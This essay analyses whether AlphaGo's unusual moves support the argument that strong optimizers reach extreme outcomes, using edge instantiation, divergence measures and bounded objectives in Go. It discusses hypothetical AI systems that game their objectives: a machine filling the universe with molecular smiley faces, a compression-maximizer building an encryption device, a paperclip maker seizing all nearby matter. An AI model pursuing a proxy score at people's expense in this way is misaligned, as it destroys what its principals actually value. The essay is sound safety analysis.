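# Strange moves and extreme outcomes: what game-playing AI shows about strong optimizers

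## The argument from AlphaGo's strange moves

DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory in London, built the computer program AlphaGo to play the board game Go. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles, by four games to one. Several of its moves looked pointless or mistaken to the professionals who commented on the match, but some of those moves turned out to be strong. Some writers on the risks of advanced AI saw the games as a small preview of a general pattern, in which a system that searches hard enough for the highest score settles on solutions that look bizarre to people. They argued that a far more capable system would, for the same reason, push the world into a bizarre and possibly disastrous state.

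This reading infers strange results from strange actions, but either can occur without the other, so a few terms help to distinguish them. An *optimizer* is a system that searches for the actions that score highest on some objective. Its *means* are the actions it takes, such as the moves of a game, and the *outcome* is the state of affairs those actions lead to. Any claim about an outcome has to specify a level of detail, since "Black won" and "Black won with these stones on these points" can describe the same game. People in this debate loosely call an optimizer strong when it finds higher-scoring actions than capable humans do.

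### How AlphaGo chose a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 250 legal moves per position and about 150 moves per game, compared with 35 and 80 for chess. No program can examine every possible sequence of moves in a game of that size, so AlphaGo had to choose which sequences to look at and judge positions long before the game ended.

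AlphaGo combined two kinds of neural network with a tree search. The team trained a *policy network* on 30 million positions from an online Go server to give every legal move a probability, roughly the chance that a strong human player would choose it. On positions held back from training, the move it rated most likely matched the human move 57% of the time. The team then copied this network and improved the copy by playing it against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game. Games between copies of the improved network supplied the training data for a *value network*, which estimates from a single position who will win. During a real game, the tree search simulates many continuations. At each step of a simulation, it follows the move *a* with the highest sum *Q*(*a*) + *u*(*a*). Here *Q* is the average evaluation of the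 continuations already tried through that move, and *u* is a bonus proportional to *P*(*a*) / (1 + *N*(*a*)), where *P* is the human-move probability from the first network and *N* is the number of times the search has tried the move. When a simulation reaches the edge of the explored tree, the program evaluates the position by mixing the value network's estimate with the result of quickly simulating the rest of the game. When the search stops, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

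Human habits therefore influence which moves the search tries first, but this influence fades as *N* grows, and the final choice depends on the estimated chance of winning. The reward doesn't depend on the size of a lead or on resemblance to human play. Still, human games helped guide the search that produced AlphaGo's least human moves. Silver and colleagues found that the network trained on human games worked better inside the search than the stronger self-play network. They thought this was presumably because people pick a more varied set of promising moves.

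### The match with Lee Sedol

The five games took place in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016. AlphaGo won the first three, lost the fourth and won the fifth, and every game ended when one side resigned.

AlphaGo's most famous move was the 37th of game 2, a "shoulder hit", which is a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone to press it towards the edge. Professionals would hardly have considered it at that point on the board, and Google later put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Lee took about 15 minutes to reply. In a remark on Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page, he recalled thinking that the program merely calculated probabilities until he saw the move, after which he called the program creative.

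AlphaGo's search starts from the moves humans tend to play, and Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, works backwards from the published design to explain how it still chose Move 37. The search gives only a tiny bonus to a move that humans almost never play, so the average evaluation *Q* must have been very high to make up for it. The fast playouts also imitate human play, so the high evaluation most likely came from the value network, which was trained on self-play games. Bailey adds that the move was not inevitable. A second training run, with different random choices, might never have explored moves of this type, and even the same trained program might not have sampled it during the search. Bailey also doesn't find the move very surprising, because it would have been stranger if millions of games of self-play had produced a program that mastered only the kinds of moves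 humans already play.

Move 37 was rare by human standards, and AlphaGo's search rated it highly, but how much it contributed to the win is a matter of opinion. Google DeepMind calls it pivotal and credits it with helping AlphaGo to victory. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016), a blog post from the day after the game, denies that it decided the result and cites expert commentary that had Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards. In the last quarter Lee had only one minute for each move, and he seemed to stumble for lack of time before he resigned at move 211. The post also gives reasons to doubt the commentary, since AlphaGo's internal evaluation reportedly showed a steady advantage over that closing phase and it was hard to say who could check the human commentators. Lee said that he had never felt he was leading.

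Game 4 shows that a strange move is poor evidence of strong optimization unless one also knows that the move was good. Most commentators thought Lee was losing when he played a wedge in the centre at move 78. Even other top professionals had not foreseen the move, which Google rated as improbable as AlphaGo's move 37, and it was the better of the two. AlphaGo answered it badly. At move 79 the program still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, but by move 87 the estimate had collapsed. It then played a run of moves that were strange because they were bad, and resigned at move 180.

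### Edge instantiation

The idea of *edge instantiation* links such moves to worries about AI. This is the hypothesis that, for most goals one might write down for a very capable system, the highest-scoring way to meet the goal is an extreme that people would find weird. Someone who asks for X has a typical X in mind, but under this hypothesis the top-scoring X will tend to be far from typical, or will hardly count as an X at all.

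The standard example begins with a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. He suggested that a superintelligent machine could learn to recognise human happiness from smiles, voices and body language, and could have the goal of producing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, replied that a powerful enough system with such a goal might fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces.

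The faces come out tiny because smaller smiles leave matter for more of them. Suppose the score is the number of smiles, the system controls an amount of matter *M*, and each smile uses an amount *m*. The number of smiles is then *M*/*m*, which is largest when *m* is as small as physics allows. The size of a smile is not part of the score, but it still goes to an extreme because it trades off against the number of smiles. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has observed more generally that maximizing over some variables tends to drive the unconstrained ones to extreme values. However, a variable that has no effect on the score is not pushed in any direction.

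Hibbard did not accept the example. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) complains that Yudkowsky confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them, with one particular learning algorithm. In a passage quoted in Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories*, Hibbard also objects that a superintelligent machine would recognise expressions more accurately than any human and would not be fooled by molecular pictures of smiley faces. Yudkowsky replies that any computer can tell two photographs apart by comparing their pixels, but that sorting new photographs into smiles and non-smiles is a different task, because the training photographs have to determine which of many possible boundaries is the intended one. Hibbard and Yudkowsky therefore disagree about what the score would count, since the molecular faces would earn nothing if the score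 counted only what Hibbard had in mind.

A closely related idea has a more exact statement. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, considers a programmer who wants to promote some good *V* and gives a machine the objective *U*. The programmer looks through the policies that come to mind, meaning the courses of action open to the machine, and finds that π₁ has the highest expected *U* and also does well on *V*. The machine searches a larger set. That set contains a policy π₀ with

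E[*U* | π₀] > E[*U* | π₁], while E[*V* | π₀] ≪ E[*V* | π₁].

The machine picks π₀, and the programmer gets much less of *V* than π₁ would have produced. Arbital gives the example of a 2009 talk in which Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, proposed that a machine should maximize its gains in compressing the data from its senses. He expected this goal to lead to art and science. Yudkowsky suggested from the audience that the machine would gain more by building a device that encrypts long, regular strings of digits and then reveals the key, because each key makes a mass of apparently random data compressible.

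The formula ranges over policies, and outcomes come in only through the expected values. The usual definition of edge instantiation is looser. It places the maximum at an edge of the "solution space", which can mean either the space of plans or the space of states that the plans bring about. In the smiley-face story, both the plan and the resulting state are extreme, because no person would plan such a thing and the resulting universe contains nothing that people value. Schmidhuber's encryption device is a bizarre plan, but a world with one such device, and no art or science from the machine, is disappointing and otherwise much like the present one. A plan at an edge of the space of plans may therefore lead to a quite central point in the space of states, so anyone who offers an example of edge instantiation has to say which space they mean.

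### Yudkowsky's note of March 2016

Yudkowsky (2016) applied the idea to AlphaGo in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, a note that first appeared on Facebook as AlphaGo was winning game 3. Strong professionals had judged games 1 and 2 to be close, or to favour Lee, until AlphaGo seemed to pull ahead late on. Yudkowsky suspected that the games had never been even. AlphaGo played to maximise its probability of winning, regardless of the margin, so the board could look even to a human while Lee's real chances steadily shrank.

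If that was right, he wrote, the games were a concrete example of edge instantiation. Human players who are winning usually have a visible lead on the board. AlphaGo appeared to have discarded "the 'typical' production of a visible point lead that characterizes human play", because at this level visible territory no longer matched the probability of winning. He also used the observation as an example of an "unforeseen maximum", since the program never maximized territory, although people had expected a strong opponent to build it up early.

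The note argues that the best solution should look odd because the maximum in many optimization problems lies at a corner of the space of possibilities. The mathematical claim is correct, but a corner solution need not look odd. If a baker has a fixed stock of flour and makes a constant profit on each loaf or roll, the most profitable plan is to bake only whichever earns more per kilogram of flour. That plan is a corner solution, and it is very ordinary. Whether a solution is weird "from our perspective" depends on how it compares with what people normally do or want, which can't be determined from its position in the space of possibilities.

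Players want a visible lead because it usually ends in a win. AlphaGo went without one and still won, so it gave up only the usual sign of progress, even if one could call a half-finished board without a clear leader an outcome of sorts. Hibbard's imagined machine produces smiles, which were meant to be a sign of human happiness, without the happiness he wanted. Both cases fit the description "a typical feature of the solution disappeared", but only in Hibbard's is the missing feature something that people wanted for its own sake.

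Yudkowsky comes closer to the larger worry when he discusses patience. His stock example of a misdirected superintelligence, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, would make none until it had finished its technological research and gained control of all the matter nearby. AlphaGo similarly did not need an early lead. He compares the timing of the two systems, which both delay visible gains until their position is secure. The claim that a machine would seize the matter comes from his description of the paperclip maker, not from the games.

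After game 4, he added a preface that called the note "at least partially invalidated" by the way AlphaGo lost and admitted that the defeat had surprised him. He had built the illustration on games that look even to humans and that the machine then wins, and he thought it might take several years to learn whether truly superhuman Go would share this feature. The losing moves suggested to him that the boards might have looked close because of a quirk of the Monte Carlo search rather than superior play. He thought AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", mixing moves too clever for humans to follow with a few that were simply stupid. He proposed the name "Kasparov Window", after the chess champion Garry Kasparov, for the period in which a machine is partly superhuman but still flawed enough for a person to understand and sometimes beat, and he allowed that this window might be wider than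 he had assumed.

He retracted less of what he had said about chess, where machines had been far better than human players for years. He maintained that a person who thinks a top chess program has made a mistake should conclude that their own judgment is wrong. That claim is about the quality of moves, not about whether games end in unusual positions or whether anything of value is lost along the way.

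Yudkowsky writes that Go is "a domain much less rich than the real world", with rigid laws that people understand completely. He sees this as a reason for more concern, because if a program can baffle experts in so narrow a domain, we should expect greater surprises where nobody knows all the rules. He compares this to showing someone in the 11th century the diagram of an air conditioner. Not knowing how pressure relates to heat, this person could not tell that the machine would cool a house, and would probably think the design stupid.

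This argument is persuasive about means, because a richer domain does offer more routes that people have not thought of. But an 11th-century householder who could not understand how an air conditioner works would still get the cool house they wanted. The comparison gives more reason to expect surprising methods in the real world, but leaves open whether those methods would lead to surprising outcomes.

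### The argument as four claims

The note does not give a complete argument from AlphaGo to extreme outcomes, but together with the smiley faces, it suggests one. The reconstruction below writes out the premises to make the argument easier to judge. The wording is not Yudkowsky's.

1. Strong optimizers find means that people would not choose or foresee.
2. The score they maximize leaves out things that people care about.
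3. The actions available to them can change those things.
4. Changing those things raises the score, or raises the chance of reaching it.

Therefore the outcome will be extreme in ways that people care about.

In the story of the molecular smiley faces, all four claims are true by stipulation. Nobody who asks for happiness would think of the plan (claim 1). The score counts smiles but not the people who were supposed to be smiling (claim 2). The machine can rearrange all the matter within its reach, including the matter that people are made of (claim 3). Every bit of matter it converts adds to the count (claim 4). The conclusion therefore follows within the story, but for a real system someone has to establish each claim.

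A car's route planner shows how these claims can fail separately. It minimizes travel time, and its score leaves out the colour of the houses along the road, which the residents may care about a good deal, so claim 2 holds. Claim 3 fails because the planner can only suggest turns and cannot change the colour of anything. If an engineer gave it control of a paint sprayer on the car, claim 3 would hold, but claim 4 would fail because painting houses saves no time. In both cases, the planner might find a shortcut so odd that no local driver would have thought of it, which would make claim 1 true without changing the colour of any house.

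The claims also need different kinds of evidence. Testing claim 1 means comparing what the system does with what people do in the same position, then checking that the unusual actions were good, since an unusual action can also be a blunder, as in game 4. Claim 2 depends on exactly what the score counts and on what people want from the activity. Claim 3 requires an inventory of what the system can affect. A record of its past actions is not enough, because a harmful action may have been available all along.

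Claim 4 is the hardest to establish because it concerns how the score relates to things outside it. It also has to justify the word "extreme". If a small change in something people value raises the score a little and further change adds nothing, the optimizer gains nothing by going further, and the outcome is only slightly worse. For an extreme outcome, the score has to keep rising as the change gets large, as it does for the smiley faces, where more matter always means more smiles. The clause about the *chance* of reaching the score covers systems with all-or-nothing goals, which might still take drastic steps to make success more certain.

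The Lee Sedol match bears most directly on claim 1. Move 37 is good evidence that a search guided by wins and losses can find moves that experts would pass over, though game 4 shows that an odd move is not always a deep one. But claim 1 does not establish the conclusion without the other three claims, and an extreme outcome does not require unusual methods. A machine that cuts down trees in the ordinary way will clear a forest if each tree raises its score and nothing stops it.

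## Measuring how unusual the actions are and how unusual the outcome is

Eight years before his note on AlphaGo, Yudkowsky described in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) how someone can foresee an outcome without foreseeing the actions that lead to it. He imagines Kasparov playing chess against "Mr. G", a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. In any position, he would predict the same move for either player, the one that looks best to him. His belief that Kasparov is the better player still amounts to a testable prediction that the game will end in a win for Kasparov. A vast number of final positions would fit this prediction, but it excludes every draw and every win for Mr. G.

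His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he is confident before he gets into the car that they will arrive. He doesn't need to know where the drive starts, but he does need to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the streets.

Such a prediction covers only the part of the outcome that the goal is about. Yudkowsky can't infer from the friend's destination how much fuel the trip will use or whether the car will scrape a parked van. He can be fairly sure that the friend won't cut through a playground to save a minute, but only because he knows other things about the friend. To find out how ordinary the rest of the result is, we need a way to measure actions and outcomes separately.

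### Three meanings of "extreme"

People call an outcome extreme when it ranks very high by the optimizer's standard, when it would rarely happen under the reference behaviour (usually what people do), or when some physical quantity reaches its limit. An outcome can be extreme in one of these senses and ordinary in the others.

Yudkowsky proposed a measure for high rank in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It counts the outcomes that the optimizer would like at least as much as the one it got, divides by the number of all possible outcomes, and takes the negative logarithm to base 2:

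bits of optimization = −log₂ (outcomes ranked at least as high / all outcomes).

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of an optimizer that achieves the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the fraction is 1/4, which corresponds to 2 bits of optimization. If some outcomes are more likely than others by default, the measure uses a default probability instead of this fraction. The default probability is the chance of doing at least this well without the optimizer's intervention. Yudkowsky uses logarithms because the fractions soon become tiny. For example, someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to match a play by Shakespeare.

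An outcome can rank high even if nothing tried hard to achieve it. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one reader imagines two buttons, one that produces the best possible world by your standards and one that produces a taco. The measure assigns vastly more optimization to pressing the first button, although both are equally easy to press. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objects that even a fairly high score can be evidence against an optimizer. If every optimizer in some setting would achieve at least 100 bits, a result worth 10 bits suggests that no optimizer was involved, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 tries.

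Rarity, by contrast, doesn't depend on what anyone wants. A student who guesses at random on 20 true-or-false questions will get every answer right about once in a million attempts, and every answer wrong just as rarely, even though the student would rank the first result highest and the second lowest.

A quantity at its physical limit need not be rare either. A phone charged overnight holds as much energy as its battery can store, and millions of phones are charged this way every night. The molecular smiley faces are extreme in all three senses, which may be why the senses are easy to confuse. A win at Go has the highest rank that AlphaGo's reward allows, but nearly every game has a winner, and winning doesn't require any physical quantity to reach its limit. The conclusion of the four-claim argument requires that people would mind the outcome, and none of the three senses implies this.

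### Surprisal and divergence

The *surprisal* of an event *x* is −log₂ *Q*(*x*) bits, where *Q*(*x*) is the probability of *x* under the reference behaviour, which is how people usually act. Each additional bit halves the probability.

Google DeepMind puts the chance of move 37 at 1 in 10,000, which gives a surprisal of log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits. Such a move is slightly less likely than 13 heads in a row from a fair coin. Google's post on the match attributes the figure to "our data" without describing the calculation, though AlphaGo's policy network produces probabilities of this kind. Any estimate for such a rare event is rough, but moderate errors change the surprisal only slightly. If the true chance were 1 in 20,000, the surprisal would be only one bit higher.

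A player can easily produce moves with high surprisal by playing at random. With 36 stones already on the board, about 325 points were free, so a player who chose among them at random would have played move 37 about 30 times as often as a human player would. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, writes on Google Arts & Culture that anyone can play an original move by playing at random, but that a move is truly creative only if it is also effective.

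Surprisal applies to a single event. To compare two whole patterns of behaviour, one can use the *divergence* between them, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *P* is the optimizer's distribution and *Q* the reference, then

*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log₂ [*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)].

For each action the optimizer might take, the logarithm compares the optimizer's probability of taking it with the reference player's. The sum averages these comparisons, weighted by how often the optimizer takes each action. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

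If AlphaGo was certain to play move 37 in that position, the divergence there equals the surprisal, 13.3 bits. Bailey argued that the move was not inevitable. If AlphaGo would have played it half the time and moved like a human the other half, the divergence falls to about 5.6 bits.

The same formula applies to outcomes. If the reference player would win half of the games and the optimizer is certain to win, the divergence is log₂ (1 / 0.5), or 1 bit. If AlphaGo's true chance of beating Lee was 80%, in line with the match score, the divergence from an even match is only 0.28 bits. If the reference player would win only one game in a thousand, the divergence for a certain win is about 10 bits. Such odds can be estimated from Elo ratings, the usual scale of playing strength.

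The result therefore depends on the choice of reference. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues that finding the right default distribution is essentially the whole problem, since it already has to contain the facts that make a taco easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert. The divergence also becomes infinite if the optimizer does something the reference player would never do, because *Q*(*x*) is then zero while *P*(*x*) is not. For plans without human precedent, such as building molecular machinery, an infinite value can show that people never do this, but it can't show how unusual the plan is on a finite scale.

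### How actions limit outcomes

The two divergences are related. Let *A* stand for the full record of what happened in the game, move by move, and *O* for the outcome that follows from it. Write *D*(*A*) and *D*(*O*) for the divergence between optimizer and reference player in each. Write *D*(*O* | *A*) for the average divergence that remains in the outcome once the record is known, and *D*(*A* | *O*) for the reverse. The chain rule for divergence allows one to split the total in either order:

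*D*(*A*) + *D*(*O* | *A*) = *D*(*O*) + *D*(*A* | *O*).

The rules of Go turn a given record into the same result whoever made the moves, so *D*(*O* | *A*) is zero. Divergences are never negative, so this leaves

*D*(*A*) = *D*(*O*) + *D*(*A* | *O*) ≥ *D*(*O*).

Two players' outcomes can't diverge more than the actions that produced them. This follows from the *data-processing inequality*, a standard result of information theory, which says that passing two distributions through the same process can't make them easier to tell apart. The process can involve chance, as long as chance works the same way for both players. The divergence shrinks only if the process loses information that helped to tell the distributions apart. For example, lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use the inequality to prove that swapping two variables leaves a divergence unchanged, because neither the swap nor swapping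 back can increase it.

Applying the chain rule again splits *D*(*A*) into a sum over the optimizer's moves, where each term is the average divergence at that move given everything that came before. The opponent's replies add nothing, as long as the opponent would respond to the same position in the same way whoever they were playing.

AlphaGo played 106 moves in game 2. Suppose move 37 contributed 13.3 bits and each of the other 105 moves contributed 1 bit, a figure chosen only for illustration. The actions then diverge from the reference player's by 118.3 bits, and a certain win diverges by 1 bit. The other 117.3 bits are *D*(*A* | *O*), which measures how much AlphaGo's way of winning differed from the reference player's ways of winning.

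Ordinary moves may account for much of this total. Suppose a program always plays the most popular human move, and people choose that move half the time. Each move then has a surprisal of 1 bit, so the total after 106 moves is 106 bits, even though the program differs from people only in never varying its choice. To judge whether a single move is strange, one should compare its surprisal with that of the moves people usually make in the same position.

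Small deviations are also worth watching for, because the inequality allows them to add up. If each step diverges by 0.01 bits, the outcome can diverge by as much as 10 bits after 1,000 steps. Suppose that the staff of an office place 1,000 orders a year and choose between two equally good suppliers, North and South, as if by tossing a coin. A purchasing program then takes over and picks North 56% of the time. Each order diverges from the staff's habits by about 0.01 bits, and someone who watched the program for a week would notice nothing. But if South needs more than 450 orders a year to stay in business, its chance of failing in a given year rises from about 1 in 1,150 to about three in four.

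For a yes-or-no event of this kind, one can work out how far a given total could shift the odds. If the actions diverge by *B* bits and the event has probability *q* under the reference behaviour, the inequality limits the optimizer's probability *p* of bringing it about to

*p* ≤ (*B* + 1) / log₂ (1/*q*).

With *B* = 10 and an event that normally happens once in a million times, the limit is about 55%. Ten bits spread over a thousand steps could in principle make that event about as likely as not. Whether they do depends on how the steps combine. If the program's small preferences cancel out, the outcome may not diverge at all.

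A bit count also doesn't measure the stakes. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky imagines a switch, set to an unknown position, that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. Forcing it into the right position takes one bit, the same as guaranteeing a win at Go against an equal opponent.

### Four combinations

Means and outcomes can each be ordinary or extreme, which gives four combinations.

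| | Ordinary outcome | Extreme outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary means** | A commuter takes the usual road and arrives at work. | A fishing fleet uses the nets it has always used until no fish remain. |
| **Strange means** | AlphaGo plays move 37 and wins a game of Go. | A machine turns all the matter it can reach into molecular smiley faces. |

The fishing fleet is consistent with the inequality, even though its actions are ordinary and its outcome is extreme. If the reference behaviour is how fleets normally fish, the divergence is zero for both the actions and the outcome, because normal fishing empties the sea. The outcome is extreme because the number of fish has reached its lower limit and because people wanted the fish to be there. The purchasing program is in the same box of the table for a different reason, since each of its orders looks ordinary but the whole series looks unusual.

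Someone who sees only a strange move can't tell which of the two lower boxes it belongs to. Move 37's surprisal would still have been 13.3 bits if placing the stone had also triggered a bomb.

### Where actions end and outcomes begin

All of these figures depend on how finely we describe the outcome. "The game ended" is true of every finished game, so under that description AlphaGo and the reference player don't diverge at all. "AlphaGo's side won" gives 1 bit in the example above. A much finer description would list the stones on the final board. Google DeepMind (2026) puts the number of possible positions at 10¹⁷⁰, so almost every game, between any two players, ends on a board that nobody has seen before. The finest description is the complete record of the game, which makes the outcome the same as the actions, so it diverges by the full 118.3 bits.

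Each coarser description in this series follows from the finer ones, so by the data-processing inequality, the divergence can only stay the same or grow as the description becomes finer. Someone can therefore make AlphaGo's results look extreme by describing the exact board, or ordinary by recording only who won. Two people who agree on every fact about the game could report numbers a hundred bits apart.

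A finer description also makes it harder to separate means from outcome. According to Google DeepMind's account of game 2, the stone from move 37 was in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later. Playing the stone was an action, but its position was also part of the resulting board state. Actions outside games also leave traces, such as waste heat, worn tyres and onlookers' memories.

Defining the outcome as the final state leaves out what happens along the way. A driver might get a passenger to the airport on time and unharmed but terrify her for the whole ride. An occupancy measure, which records how often a system visits each state, would at least include the time she spent afraid, but someone still has to decide which states to distinguish.

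### Choosing a description

When measuring how unusual an outcome is, the best guide is what people care about, because the argument's conclusion is about outcomes that are extreme in ways that matter to people. A number for how unusual the exact arrangement of stones was doesn't measure that.

*Measuring Optimization Power* gives a more general reason to leave some variables out of a description. Forcing the world-saving switch into position moves one bit of disorder elsewhere, for instance into a photon of waste heat. People care about the switch but not the photon, and Yudkowsky argues that optimization is possible only because minds care about some things more than others. The second law of thermodynamics requires that order in one place be offset by disorder in another, so a mind that cared equally about every physical detail could never make a net improvement. If he is right, every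 successful optimizer, people included, leaves some neglected variables more disordered than it found them. A description that gave those variables equal weight would hide the difference between a saved world and a destroyed one.

The relevant concerns have to be those of the people affected, which can differ from the optimizer's objective. *Preliminary Thoughts on Quantifying Optimisation* groups states of the world only by their value on the optimizer's objective. This is sensible for measuring how much work the optimizer has done, but it would be useless for judging Hibbard's imagined machine. If the objective counts smiles, a universe of molecular faces and a world of contented people fall into the same group whenever they contain the same number of smiles, so the grouping leaves out the difference that Hibbard and Yudkowsky were arguing about.

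Describing outcomes by what people care about also settles many borderline cases. If people care how a result comes about, that belongs in the description of the outcome. Most people would say that winning a chess game with moves from a hidden phone is a different outcome from winning it fairly. But as far as the match result is concerned, nobody minds whether AlphaGo wins with a shoulder hit or a more familiar move, so the choice of move is part of the means.

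Comparing people with each other can show whether a description of the outcome is too detailed. If the outcomes of two equally strong professionals with different styles are as far apart as AlphaGo's are from either of theirs, the measurement reflects individual style and can't show that a machine has done something extreme. A description that records the exact final board would almost certainly fail this test.

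A description is too coarse if it gives the same label to two outcomes when people care which one happens. "We arrived at the airport" covers both a quiet drive and a drive in which the friend knocked down a cyclist. An analyst who used only that label would find the friend's driving ordinary. Describing outcomes too coarsely is the more dangerous mistake when assessing an AI system, because the missing detail may be the harm that the assessment was meant to find.

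A description chosen after the fact can also make any outcome look unusual. If someone tosses a coin 30 times, any sequence they get had a chance of about one in a billion. An observer could then claim that a hidden mind had wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky replies that assuming such a mind is worthwhile only if it shortens the total message, which includes both the words needed to state what the mind wants and those needed to record what happened. Describing a random sequence as a goal doesn't make the message any shorter. The same test works for descriptions of outcomes. Anyone could have written down "Black wins" before game 2 began, but only someone who had seen the game would think of the category "Black wins after a shoulder hit at move 37".

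Even with these checks, reasonable people can disagree about how unusual an outcome is because they care about different things. If only the winner matters, game 2 ended in an ordinary win for Black. But someone who values Go as a living tradition would also count how people play the game afterwards. Google DeepMind says move 37 overturned centuries of traditional wisdom and that players of all levels have studied it since. By that measure the outcome was unusual, though many players would welcome the change.

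## Checking what the scoring lets a win be

The first check on any argument from strange moves to extreme outcomes is to see which outcomes the scoring rule scores differently. An optimizer has a reason to prefer one outcome to another only if the rule scores them differently, or if one makes a higher score more likely later. In Go, AlphaGo's reward gives White the same +1 for winning by 4 points as for winning by 40. If the reward were instead one unit per point of the margin, the 4-point win would get a tenth of the reward of the 40-point win. Only this second rule gives White a reason to keep taking territory after the win is safe.

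AlphaGo's reward has only two values, one for a win and one for a loss. This makes it a *bounded objective*, meaning a score with a highest value that the player can reach. Once a player has won, it gains nothing by going further. Other scores have a ceiling that play can only approach, for instance if each further point is worth half as much as the one before, so the player always gains a little by going further.

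### More strength, same result

Elo ratings show how quickly a win-or-lose game runs out of room for improvement. If one player's rating is *D* points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Every extra 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, but the expected score can't pass 1. The last column of the table uses the divergence from the previous section and compares the match result with that of two equal players, in a game without draws.

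| Rating lead | Expected score | Losses per 1,000 games | Divergence from an even match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 500 | 0 bits |
| 400 | 0.909 | 91 | 0.56 bits |
| 800 | 0.990 | 10 | 0.92 bits |
| 1,200 | 0.999 | 1 | 0.99 bits |

A 400-point lead prevents about 409 losses in 1,000 games, the next 400 points prevent 81 more, and the 400 after that prevent 9. The divergence never exceeds 1 bit, however strong the player becomes.

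The same thing happened with a real program, KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns by playing against itself. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) rates the best network of each size from KataGo's main 19-day run. The first, finished in less than a day, played like a strong or top amateur and was rated −1276 on a scale where an earlier superhuman program was rated about 0. Later networks reached −850, −329 and +76. By the Elo formula, the second network would score 0.92 against the first, the third 0.996 and the last 0.9996. The last eleven and a half days of training, more than half the run, would reduce the program's losses to that first network from about 4 in 1,000 to about 4 in 10,000.

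In chess, machines are already so far ahead of people that a higher rating would barely raise their expected score. The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* puts the chess program Stockfish at about 3700 and the highest human rating ever at 2882. That lead gives Stockfish an expected score of 0.991 out of 1 per game, though the comparison is rough because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines. A program rated 4500 could score less than one point more over a hundred games.

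Extra strength is easier to see if the weaker player gets a head start. The same essay mentions that Komodo, another chess engine, beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura in 2020 after starting two pawns down. In Go, the weaker player can begin with extra stones on the board. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played KataGo with a two-stone head start, which The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) equates to a lead of 18.5 points. He lost the first game and won the next two, by 4.5 and 11.5 points. Before the match, some analysts had suggested that a human might need six stones.

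Shin said afterwards that he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently on these terms, and three games are too few to determine the right handicap. But they suggest that the strongest open Go program's advantage over the strongest human is worth about 18 points, or 5% of the 361-point board. So even when the outcome includes the score as well as the winner, the program's results are fairly close to human ones.

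### Why AlphaGo won by half a point

AlphaGo's most famous narrow win came on 23 May 2017, against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. Google's press release *Day 1* (2017) confirms that the margin was half a point, the smallest possible. White usually receives 7.5 points, called *komi*, to make up for moving second, and the half point in komi rules out a draw.

Demis Hassabis explained at the press conference that AlphaGo maximizes its probability of winning, not the size of its lead (VentureBeat, *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks*, 2017). Suppose a quiet move is certain to win by half a point, while an ambitious move wins by 20 points 95% of the time and loses by half a point the other 5%. The ambitious move has an average margin of about 19 points. But AlphaGo's scoring counts any win as 1 and any loss as −1, so the ambitious move's average reward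 is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, compared with 1 for the quiet move. AlphaGo should therefore play the quiet move, giving up a likely gain of nearly 20 points to remove a 5% risk of losing.

KataGo would choose differently. In addition to the reward for winning, Wu gave it a smaller reward for points, mainly to make it more useful for analysing human games and for playing with handicaps. If *x* is the final margin, the total is

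*U*(*x*) = sign(*x*) + *c* · (2/π) · arctan((*x* − *x*₀) / *b*).

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, *b* is the width of the board (19 for full size) and *c* sets the weight of the points. Wu set *c* to 0.5 for the first two days of the main run and 0.4 afterwards. Before each move, the program sets *x*₀ to the margin it currently predicts, so the curve is steepest there. The curve flattens far from *x*₀, so an improbably large win adds little.

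If KataGo predicts a 10-point win in the invented position, the quiet move is worth 1 − 0.12 = 0.88. The ambitious move averages 1.01, so KataGo should choose it, and should keep doing so until that move's chance of winning falls to about 89%. Near the predicted margin, KataGo's scoring counts one extra point about as much as two-thirds of a percentage point of winning probability, while AlphaGo's doesn't count it at all.

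The reward for points never outweighs the result of the game. With *c* = 0.4, every win scores more than 0.6 and every loss less than −0.6, so KataGo should always prefer the narrowest certain win to the narrowest certain loss.

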